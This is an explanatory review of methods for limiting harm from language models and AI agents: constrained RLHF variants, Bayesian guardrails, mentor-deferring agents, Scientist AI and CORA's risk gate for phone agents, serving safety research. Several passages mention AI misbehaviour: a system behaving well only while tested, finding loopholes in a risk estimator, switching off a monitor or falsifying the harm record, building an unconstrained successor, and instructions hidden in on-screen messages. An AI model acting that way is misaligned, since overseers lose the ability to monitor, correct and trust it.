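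## Training language models under a limit on average harm

A car that follows RSS checks its distance continually while it drives. A limit on harm in language model training instead applies to the model's whole policy, which determines how likely the model is to give each possible answer to each prompt. A policy that meets the limit may still give some harmful answers. Stopping them would take a separate check when the model is used, like the thresholds that some computer-using agents apply to each action.

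Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score called the reward, and training makes the language model more likely to give answers with high rewards. With a single reward, people have to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness in each comparison. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

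Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgements. Their annotators ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learned the harmlessness rankings and the labels, and gives harmful answers positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward that satisfies

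average cost over prompts and answers ≤ limit

The researchers originally wanted a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt. They settled for limiting the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe.

### An adjustable price for harm

Safe RLHF trains the policy to maximise reward − λ × cost, where λ is a weight that changes during training. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −4. At λ = 0.5, the harmful answer scores 4 and the refusal 3. At λ = 1, the harmful answer scores 3 and the refusal 5, so training now favours the refusal.

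In the last of three rounds of training, the limit was −3 and λ started at 1. If the average cost had been 2, above the limit, one update would have raised λ to 1.22. An average cost of −8, below the limit, would have lowered it to 0.82.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes λ as a "shadow price for harmfulness". It proves that the best policy's average cost never rises as λ increases, so a simple search can find the right λ. The method needs no further training of the language model. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the system picks the one with the highest reward − λ × cost. Although the system chooses among individual answers, the limit applies only to average cost.

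Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Human annotators judged 53% of its answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of Safe RLHF. Between rounds, the researchers also wrote new prompts to attack the model and added them to the training data, so the improvement cannot all be credited to the limit. They compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed ones, from 0.01 to 100, and none of these did as well on helpfulness and harmlessness together. These results show that the method worked on an early model, but they provide little evidence about how harmful the much more capable models of 2026 are.

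### Harmless answers that pay for harmful ones

Suppose a policy gives 90 answers with a harm score of −1 and 10 answers with a harm score of 8. The average is (−90 + 80) / 100 = −0.1, so the policy meets a limit of 0 even though a tenth of its answers are harmful. If the harmless answers scored −10 each, the harmful ones could score up to 90 each and the policy would still meet the limit.

If harm scores can be negative, a policy can meet a limit on average harm by offsetting harmful answers to difficult prompts with needlessly cautious answers to easy ones. If scores were never negative, a limit of 0 on the average would allow no harm at all, and by Markov's inequality, any higher limit would cap the probability of severe harm. The inequality does not apply to scores that can be negative, so a limit on their average does not provide that cap.

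Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method, RePO, replaces each answer's cost with max(0, cost) before averaging, so the harmless answers in the example count as 0 and the average becomes 0.8. The penalty weight rises, up to a fixed maximum, as long as any answer in the training batch has a positive cost.

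A limit of zero on the average excess is a worst-case limit, because any harmful answer with positive probability breaks it. A language model usually gives almost any text a tiny probability, so no realistic policy can meet such a limit exactly. RePO therefore penalizes harmful answers strongly but doesn't eliminate them. The table shows results on test prompts, scored by the same learned cost and reward models used in training.

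| Model | Training | Average cost | Answers with cost of at most 0 | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44% | |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | basic fine-tuning | 7.51 | 42% | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | +0.16 |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost is well below zero, but 23% of its answers have positive costs. RePO reduces that share to 9% without lowering the average reward. GPT-4, a separate judge used on a partly different set of prompts, rated 69% of the model's answers safe after RePO and 46% after Safe RLHF. These ratings support the ranking of the two methods but suggest that the percentages in the table are too optimistic.

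Whether the formula ignores negative values before or after averaging matters a great deal. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also penalise only the excess over the limit, but they average first. In the example the average is −0.1, so the penalty is zero and harmless answers still offset harmful ones. The paper acknowledges that its method enforces safety on average, and argues that a limit on every answer would make training brittle.

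Their costs lie between 0 and 1, which reduces the problem. If the limit is 0.1, a policy can meet it with 90% of its answers at a cost of 0.01 and 10% at a cost of 0.9, since the average is 0.099. But Markov's inequality again limits the share of answers with a cost of 0.9 or more, here to about 11%.

### Allowing for sampling error

Developers can only estimate a policy's average cost from a sample of prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test for this, in a method they call HC-RLHF. They set aside some prompts, train the policy on the others under a stricter limit, and then calculate an upper bound on the average cost from the prompts they set aside:

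sample average + t × (sample standard deviation) / √m

Here m is the number of prompts in the test, and t depends on the desired confidence and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence in a large sample. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the policy; otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". At 90% confidence, the probability of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most 10%, if the sample average is approximately normally distributed and users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

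The test still lets harmless answers offset harmful ones. The policy with 90 answers at −1 and 10 at 8 has a standard deviation of 2.7. With 100 test prompts in these proportions, the bound is 0.25 and the policy fails a limit of 0. With 4,000 prompts, the bound is −0.045 and the policy passes. More data make the developer more certain of the average, and so more willing to accept a policy that gives harmful answers a tenth of the time.

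In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the method never returned a policy that exceeded the limit. That fits the guarantee, but 30 trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of just under 10%. Chittepu and colleagues also tried limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, once each, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They then used GPT-4 to compare the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. HC-RLHF's answer was rated less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. It was rated more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%.

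The proof treats "No Solution Found" as a safe result. In practice, a developer who gets this result may go back to the original model, which could be much more harmful than the policy that failed. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, more than half of the untrained models' answers had positive costs.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a method that compares the policy's whole distribution of costs, not only the average, with that of a reference model. The reference is usually the model before this stage of training.

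The ideal is first-order stochastic dominance, which requires every quantile of the new policy's cost to be at or below the same quantile for the reference:

Q_new(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q between 0 and 1

Equivalently, the new policy is no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost level. Dominance therefore guarantees that the average cost, every quantile and every tail average are no higher than under the reference. But dominance is a relative standard, so a policy can dominate a very harmful reference and still be quite harmful.

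Dominance also pools the answers to all prompts. Suppose the reference has a cost of 0 on one prompt and 10 on another, and the new policy has costs of 9 and −1 on the same prompts. Sorted from lowest to highest, the new policy's costs are −1 and 9, and the reference's are 0 and 10. The new policy dominates because each of its sorted costs is lower, even though its answer to the first prompt is much more harmful than the reference's.

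To focus on the worst answers, RAD can weight the quantiles. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all quantiles of the cost:

ρ(X) = ∫ w(q) × Q(q) dq, for q from 0 to 1

The weights w(q) are never negative, never fall as q rises, and average 1. Measures with such weights satisfy the coherence axioms from finance. The table applies three of these measures to the policy with 90 answers at −1 and 10 at 8.

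| Weights | Resulting measure | Value | Meets a limit of 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | average | −0.1 | yes |
| 2q | between the two | 0.71 | no |
| 10 above q = 0.9, otherwise 0 | 90% tail average | 8 | no |

### A training rule that counts only improvements

Training a policy to satisfy dominance exactly is difficult, so RAD uses a substitute. It adds up the quantiles' improvements over the reference and requires the total to reach a minimum κ, which is 10 in the experiments:

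∫ w(q) × max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ

The formula counts zero wherever the new policy is worse than the reference, however much worse it is, so it does not prevent a worse tail. Suppose the reference has a cost of 0 on 90% of answers and 10 on the other 10%, while the new policy has a cost of −20 on 90% and 300 on 10%. With equal weights, the improvements add up to 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the new policy passes, although the cost of its worst answers is thirty times the reference's and its average cost is 12 rather than 1.

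Putting all the weight on the worst 10% doesn't solve this. Suppose all of those answers have a harm score of 20 under the reference. Under the new policy, nine-tenths of them score 5 and the rest, 1% of all answers, score 1,000. The weighted improvement is 10 × 0.09 × 15 = 13.5, so the policy passes even though the 90% tail average rises from 20 to 104.5.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the fall in a spectral risk measure equals the weighted improvements minus the weighted deteriorations. Their guarantee that the measure falls by at least κ therefore holds only if there are no deteriorations. They report that deteriorations typically approach zero as training proceeds, but the rule does not require this. A rule that required the deteriorations to total zero would enforce dominance directly, at least at every quantile with a positive weight.

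### Results for RAD and other tail-sensitive methods

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmfulness. They ran each version three times. The second column of the table shows the share of test answers that the learned cost model scored as safe. For the last column, GPT-4o-mini compared each version's answers with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

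| Training | Safe answers | Less harmful / tie / more harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | 12% / 20% / 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| RAD, 90% quantile | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| RAD, weights of 2q | 94% | 34% / 37% / 29% |
| RAD, exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |
| RAD, 90% tail average | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |

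RAD improves on Safe RLHF mainly when the weights favour the tail. With equal weights, it does no better on either test. The quantile version varies most between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in its share of safe answers. The tail-average version has the highest share of safe answers, but its lead on HarmBench is small compared with the variation between runs.

That version had a lower tail average than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and the reward model scored its answers as better less often. The version with exponentially rising weights was about as helpful as Safe RLHF and may be the better compromise, although three runs of one small model are not much evidence. All versions had a lower average cost than the reference, and the tail-average version also had a lower tail average, so the loophole in the training rule did not make the overall result worse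 in these runs.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, risk-averse RLHF, that maximises the average reward of the worst answers to each prompt. Taking the tail separately for each prompt includes the worst answers to ordinary prompts, which a tail pooled across prompts might leave out. The method then averages over prompts, so a good result on one prompt can make up for a bad one on another. It also sets no limit that a policy must meet.

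Liu and colleagues train a single model whose caution users can adjust by choosing what share of the worst answers counts. In their tests, it performed about as well as models trained separately for each setting. Adjusting the model's parameters controlled its caution more reliably than describing the setting in the prompt.

### Errors in the learned cost

All the limits on harm above apply to the scores of a learned model, which can be wrong. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) similarly distinguishes a "gold reward" that reflects what people really want from the learned "proxy reward" used in training.

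When a cost model underestimates the harm of rare answers, the error is larger in the tail average than in the overall average. Suppose 99% of answers have a cost of −1 and the other 1% have a true cost of 100, but the cost model scores them all at −1. The true average is 0.01 and the measured average is −1, an error of about 1. The true 95% tail average is (0.01 × 100 − 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = 19.2, but the measured one is also −1, so the error is 20 times as large. Neither RAD nor any other way of combining the scores can detect the missed harm, because every score, and therefore every quantile, is −1.

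If the cost model underrates the harm of a certain kind of answer and the reward model scores it highly, training can make the policy give that kind of answer more often. Developers limit this by penalising policies that move too far from the reference model. Evaluating the policy with the same cost model would not reveal these errors, so evaluations by people or by another model are more informative.

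Dai and colleagues' cost models correctly classified between 85% and 96% of test answers as safe or unsafe. A Safe RLHF cost model did much worse on Pandit and colleagues' own prompts. It scored only 94 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF policy as safe, and people agreed on 86 of those. People confirmed at least 714 of the 1,000 as safe, so the model had wrongly rejected more than 600. It rejected one answer that refused to help with obtaining government data and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical", seemingly because of the answer's words rather than its meaning.

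Pandit and colleagues blame part of this on learning from comparisons. When both answers in a pair are harmless, the cost model has to give one of them a higher cost. Six answers to a prompt produce 15 comparisons but only six safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Their replacement cost model learns from labels alone. It accepted 786 of the same answers, but 72 of those were unsafe. A cost model can be much better at recognising harmless answers and still miss many harmful ones.

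A cost model trained only on comparisons, without any labels, has no fixed zero point. The training formula depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well. HC-RLHF trains its cost model this way, so a limit of 0 has no definite meaning. RAD's training rule is unaffected because it compares the policy's costs with the reference's, and a constant added to both cancels out. However, the share of answers RAD reports as safe still depends on where zero lies.

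*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes algorithms that learn from human preferences without fitting a reward model first, which removes one source of error. It also extends the limit from single answers to continuing conversations, and proves that training converges. The limit still applies to average harm, and people's judgements can also be unreliable, as Dai and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other on safety only 67% of the time.

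## A Bayesian guardrail for an AI agent: average opinion or most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail, a program that estimates the probability that an AI agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit. The guardrail keeps many models of the world and checks each action against them, instead of relying on a single learned cost model.

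Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind current AI systems, writes in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that safety tests before release are only spot checks. Conditions in use may differ from those in the test, and an AI system may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. A guardrail that runs alongside the agent has to judge only the action the agent is proposing.

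### Chance and uncertainty about theories

Suppose an agent that manages a company's server proposes to delete a folder of old files. The risk depends on the backups, and the agent has three theories about their state.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if the agent deletes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full backups | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Partial backups | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
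| Broken backups | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

The third column is about chance, since even someone who knew the state of the backups could not be certain whether the company will ever need a lost file. The second column is about which theory is true. The agent starts with a prior probability for each theory. After every observation, it multiplies each theory's probability by the probability that theory assigned to the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the updated probabilities are called posteriors.

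Bengio and colleagues study three ways to turn such a table into one number that a guardrail can compare with a limit, here 0.05.

The average rule adds up the last column, which gives 0.0349, so the agent may delete the folder. If the posteriors are right, this is the probability of harm. To explain why someone might want a stricter rule, Bengio and colleagues describe a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If that person is in the minority, a vote can go badly wrong. Always following the most worried member would be safe, but a very implausible theory could block every action. The other two rules therefore take plausibility into account.

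The product rule picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm, then compares that theory's probability of harm with the limit. Here it picks the theory that the backups are broken. That theory's probability of harm, 0.9, is above the limit, so the rule blocks the action.

The plausible-set rule goes through the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one that satisfies

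posterior of the theory ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all theories before it)

The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories it has kept. It keeps the theory that the backups are partial if α is at most 0.08/0.98, or about 0.082, and the theory that they are broken if α is at most 0.02.

| Rule | Number compared with 0.05 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.0349 | permit |
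| Product | 0.9 | refuse |
| Plausible set, α = 0.1 | 0.001 | permit |
| Plausible set, α = 0.05 | 0.2 | refuse |
| Plausible set, α = 0.01 | 0.9 | refuse |

At α = 0.1, the plausible-set rule is less cautious than the average because it excludes both theories that predict serious harm. The rule averages within each plausible theory, then takes the worst case across them. For a given set of theories, it has the same form as the coherent measures from finance, which take the largest average over a set of distributions.

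The product rule is not coherent because it violates monotonicity. Suppose a second folder has harm probabilities of 0.03, 0.2 and 0.9 under the three theories. Deleting it is at least as dangerous as deleting the first folder under every theory. But the largest product is 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.027, so the rule uses 0.03 and permits the deletion, even though it blocks deletion of the safer first folder. The average rule blocks deletion of the second folder, since the average is 0.061.

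A rule that refuses an action may permit it after more evidence. Suppose the agent tests the backups by restoring files chosen at random. Each test is certain to succeed if the backups are full, and succeeds with probability 0.8 if they are partial and 0.1 if they are broken. The plausible-set rule then permits deleting the first folder after three successes in a row at α = 0.05, or ten at α = 0.01. The product rule requires thirteen. In this example the agent can gather evidence without risk, which isn't always possible.

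### When the rules are guaranteed to be cautious enough

Bengio and colleagues prove a guarantee for the product rule in their Proposition 3.3. They assume that the set of theories is countable and no two theories are the same distribution, that the true theory is in the set and has a prior above zero, and that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, there is a point after which the rule never underestimates the true probability of harm.

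The reason is that enough data of this kind makes the true theory the most plausible one. From then on,

true theory's posterior × chosen theory's harm ≥ chosen theory's posterior × chosen theory's harm ≥ true theory's posterior × true theory's harm

The first step holds because no posterior is larger than the true theory's, and the second because the rule chooses the largest product. Dividing by the true theory's posterior shows that the chosen theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's. But nobody knows when the true theory's posterior will be at least as large as every other theory's. An agent's observations are also rarely independent draws, because its actions affect what it sees next.

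Proposition 4.5, the guarantee for the plausible-set rule, needs no independence and holds from the first step. It still requires a list of theories that includes the true one with a prior above zero. For any δ between 0 and 1,

if α < δ × the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest one in the plausible set

This covers every step and every action the agent might consider. The proof shows that the evidence is unlikely ever to count strongly against the true theory. Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent gives probability 0.5 to that theory and 0.5 to the theory that the coin lands heads 80% of the time. If the coin lands heads, the posterior of the true theory falls from 0.5 to 0.385. If it lands tails, it rises to 0.714. The reciprocals of these posteriors are 2.6 and 1.4, which average to 2, the reciprocal of the original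 0.5.

In general, the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior never rises on average. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale, and Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had a probability greater than δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, an investor could buy the share, sell it if it reached that price, and profit on average. The probability is therefore at most δ, a result known as Ville's inequality. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

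If the prior is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, that floor is 0.005. The running total of posteriors never exceeds 1, so a theory with a posterior of at least α is always in the set. Any α below 0.005 therefore keeps the true theory in the set with probability at least 95%.

A larger α can permanently exclude the true theory. Suppose the true theory assigns a 5% probability to some first observation, a rival theory assigns it 100%, and the two agree on everything afterwards. If the observation occurs, the true theory's posterior falls from 0.1 to about 0.0055 and stays there, so a guardrail with α = 0.01 would exclude it from then on.

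The designer doesn't know the true theory's prior, which may be tiny. If the prior is spread evenly over a million theories and δ is 0.01, α has to be below one in a hundred million. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't use α, which divides the largest product by δ times the true theory's prior. With a largest product of 0.018, a prior of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, that bound is 3.6, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

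Even when the guarantee applies, it can fail with probability up to δ, so the probability of harm can exceed the limit. With a limit of 0.05 and a δ of 0.05, a permitted action can cause harm with a probability of up to about 10%. The limit also applies to each action separately, so the total risk grows as the agent keeps acting.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and learns from the rewards. Their bandit has 10 arms, each with some of 10 possible features. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and each reward is this average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists. Each is treated as a theory, and all have the same prior probability.

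If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent tends to choose arms with high expected rewards, which are also the most likely to cause an explosion. The researchers intended this to resemble cases where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm.

They ran 10,000 episodes with several limits on the probability of an explosion. For comparison, they included a guardrail with access to the true theory, which the others did not have.

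| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | almost none at strict limits, many at 0.1 | generally higher than with the average rule |
| Average | none at strict limits, many at looser ones | generally lower than with the true theory |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | many | higher, until early explosions cut episodes short |
| Plausible set, middling α | sometimes more than with the average rule, sometimes fewer | close to the average rule |
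| Plausible set, α near 0 | few | low |
| Product | few | low |

Knowing the true theory did not prevent explosions at a limit of 0.1, because an agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of an explosion. The results for the plausible-set rule are more discouraging, because it did not clearly improve on the average opinion at intermediate values of α and rejected almost every action when α was near 0.

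The guarantee requires an α near 0. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so α must be below δ/1,024. With an α that small, the plausible set contains all 1,024 theories at the first step. Under one of them, every feature yields a reward. The explosion threshold is about 4.1, so at a limit of 0.1 the guardrail permits only arms with at most two features. About 57% of episodes have no such arm and end before the agent acts. The average rule permits arms with up to four features, and about 99% of episodes have at least one such arm.

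The researchers also measured how often the plausible-set rule overestimated the risk. They let an agent choose arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no rejections or explosions. The theory guarantees that the estimate is high enough in at least 1 − 1,024 × α of cases. This minimum is about 90% for α = 0.0001, and there is no guarantee once α exceeds about 0.001. At larger values of α, the actual share was well above the minimum.

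But for arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, a large α usually produced an underestimate. The high overall share came from less dangerous arms and, as with Simeone's easy and hard cases, hid a low share on the arms where underestimates matter most.

### Why untried actions look dangerous

More data would not necessarily fix the overcaution. A theory could match the true one except for an added clause saying that disaster follows if the agent ever presses a certain button. Until the agent presses it, both theories make the same predictions about what is observed, so no amount of data can separate them. If the theory with the clause starts out a thousand times less plausible than the true one, that ratio will not change as data accumulates.

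Once the evidence has ruled out the other theories, the disaster theory has a posterior of about 0.001. Under the average rule, it adds only about 0.001 to the estimated risk of pressing the button. A plausible-set rule with α below 0.001 forbids pressing the button, even if it is harmless. The guarantee can require an α of one in a hundred million, so a guardrail with that guarantee may block almost any untried action that a short clause can describe.

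An earlier agent, described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), relies on such theories for its safety. It collects its theories, starting with the most plausible, until they cover a share β of the posterior. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of these theories. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a disaster theory predicts a reward of 0 forever. If every policy has a worst-case value of 0, the agent lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the action. It also sometimes defers when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

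Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause a given unprecedented event is at most

(1 − β) / (prior of the theory that the event brings disaster)

If that prior is 0.001, a β of 0.99999 limits the probability to 1%. The proof uses the same kind of martingale argument. Nobody has to define the disaster in advance, but a program must be able to recognise it within set limits on time and memory. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it defers falls to zero.

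The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Its pessimism doesn't prevent this because the mentor has already tried both options.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes an agent similarly cautious by averaging over its theories. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its theories allow a reward as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value, averaged over all theories, falls to −1 or below.

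Suppose the theories that predict −L forever have total probability p. The expected value is then at most (1 − p) − p × L, which is −1 when p = 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to bring in the mentor. A rule based on the average can therefore be as cautious as anyone likes if the imagined harm is large enough.

To guarantee that the agent never causes a particular event before a mentor does, L must double with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. A larger L also raises the bound on how often the agent hands over control for safety. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to achieve anything that requires more skill than its mentors have. It might also build a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

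Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could make their guardrail less overcautious too. A mentor who presses the button safely refutes the disaster theory. This helps only with actions the mentor is able and willing to try.

### Missing theories, approximations and false records

All of these guarantees require the true theory to be on the list. Suppose an action does harm exactly when a fair coin lands heads, but the agent's only theories are that the coin lands heads 80% or 20% of the time. Each head makes the first theory four times as plausible relative to the second, and each tail does the reverse. Sooner or later, tails will outnumber heads by four. The 80% theory then has a posterior of about 0.004, so a guardrail with α = 0.01 drops it and estimates the risk at 20% when it is 50%. Bengio and colleagues use coins like this to show that the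 posterior may never converge.

Including more theories makes it less likely that the true theory is missing. But it also spreads the prior more thinly, so the guarantee needs a smaller α and the guardrail becomes more cautious. If the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the posterior still concentrates on the theories that best predict the data as a whole, but these may be wrong about a rare kind of harm.

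Computation is a more immediate obstacle. The bandit has only 1,024 theories, few enough for exact calculations, but an agent working in the real world would need vastly more. In a forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent*, one of the paper's co-authors conceded that obtaining the Bayesian estimates is probably the hard part. The post describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

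Bengio hopes to train neural networks to approximate the posteriors. More computing power would bring these approximations closer to the exact posteriors without unlimited data, so safety might improve as AI systems become more powerful. But the plausible-set rule also requires a search for the theory that predicts the most harm, and if the search misses that theory, the estimate will be too low. Bengio also warns that an agent could learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

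Agents could also tamper with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the monitoring system records it. The theories agree as long as the monitoring works, so data cannot separate them. Suppose also that the first theory has a posterior of 0.02 and gives a 90% probability of harm from switching off the monitor, while the second gives zero. The average is then 0.018, so a limit of 0.05 would permit switching off the monitor. The plausible-set rule would refuse if α is at most 0.02.

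This protects only against the first act of tampering, and only if the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful. Once the record is false, new data favour the theory that predicts the record, and the theory about real harm may drop out of the set of plausible theories.

### Measuring harm against refusal

A newer proposal changes what the guardrail measures. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe Scientist AI, a design in which a neural network estimates the probabilities of statements without pursuing goals of its own. Separate code decides whether to release an answer. It compares the probability of harm if the system releases the answer, p, with the probability if it withholds the answer, p₀:

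added log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

The system withholds the answer if this difference reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.69, for example, stops any answer that at least doubles the odds of harm. The table compares this rule with a limit of 0.05 on the probability of harm.

| Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Limit of 0.05 on probability | Added log-odds | Threshold of 0.69 |
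|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | release | 2.30 | withhold |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | withhold | 0.23 | release |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | withhold | −0.54 | release |

The new measure counts only the harm the answer adds. It is strict when the background risk is tiny, which suits catastrophes that would otherwise be very unlikely. When the background risk is high, it can permit an answer that adds four percentage points of harm.

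The network approximates the posterior average, so this guardrail doesn't take the worst case over plausible theories. It can still be stricter than a limit on the average probability of harm, because it measures the increase in log-odds. In the server example, if leaving the folder alone does harm with probability 0.001, deleting it raises the average probability to 0.0349 and the log-odds by 3.6. The guardrail would refuse the deletion, although 0.0349 is within the earlier limit.

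*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also addresses the worry that the risk estimator itself could be dangerous. Training never rewards the network for the consequences of its answers, so a network that steers the world towards harm should arise only by accident. The paper proves that the probability of getting such a network is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous networks among untrained ones with similar prediction errors, and the largest factor by which training could multiply that share.

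The paper argues that the product is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. To harm 100 users over 100 conversation turns each, a network would have to misjudge 10,000 answers. If 1% of networks made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, only one network in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. The paper offers this only as an illustration, and a single misunderstanding could cause many mistakes at once. Neither factor can be computed directly in practice. The proof also measures danger by the exact posterior, so it does not cover harm whose probability is too low under the posterior. This could happen if the backups are broken but the posterior probability of that is only 2%.

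The comparison with withholding assumes that withholding is the conservative option. The paper says that cases where abstention is risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a conservative default action. Suppose the server's disk is nearly full, and doing nothing has a 0.4 probability of crashing it and destroying data. Deleting the old folder, with a 0.0349 probability of harm, is now much safer than doing nothing. But under the theory that the backups are broken, deletion has a 0.9 probability of harm, so a guardrail that follows the most cautious plausible theory still blocks the deletion and leaves the company with the 0.4 risk.

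A dangerous baseline can also make the relative measure too lenient. If the agent proposes to delete a different folder, with a 35% chance of harm, the guardrail also permits that, because 35% is less than the baseline's 40%. Suppose the agent could instead stop new uploads and alert an administrator, with a 1% chance of harm, and the guardrail used that as the baseline. Deleting the old folder would then add 1.28 to the log-odds of harm, and deleting the other one would add 3.98. The guardrail would refuse both, and the agent would stop new uploads and alert the administrator.

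## Computer-using AI agents: setting the threshold from recorded harm

Unlike a Bayesian guardrail, which needs a list of theories that includes the true one, another kind of gate needs only a record of past actions labelled as harmful or harmless. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies such a gate to AI agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Such an agent might send money to the wrong person or follow an instruction that someone has hidden in an on-screen message.

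CORA checks each step the agent proposes without changing the agent itself. A model called the Guardian uses the user's goal and the screen to give the proposed step a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is at or below a threshold, the phone carries out the step. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to ask the user, make the agent reconsider or stop the task.

A Guardian's score can be useful without being an accurate probability, as long as harmful steps tend to score higher than harmless ones. For example, the Guardian might give 0.9 to steps that do harm only 5% of the time. The labelled record still shows how much harm each threshold would have allowed.

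### Calibrating the threshold

CORA chooses its threshold by conformal risk control, a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. It uses n labelled examples that played no part in training the Guardian. For a given threshold, let k be the number of examples that are harmful and score low enough for the phone to execute them. The method raises the threshold as far as it can while

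(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

With 999 examples and a target of 1%, k can be at most 9, so the threshold can rise to just below the tenth-lowest score among the harmful examples. With 99 examples, k must be 0. With fewer than 99, the left side exceeds 1% even when k is 0, so no threshold qualifies and the agent may not execute anything on its own.

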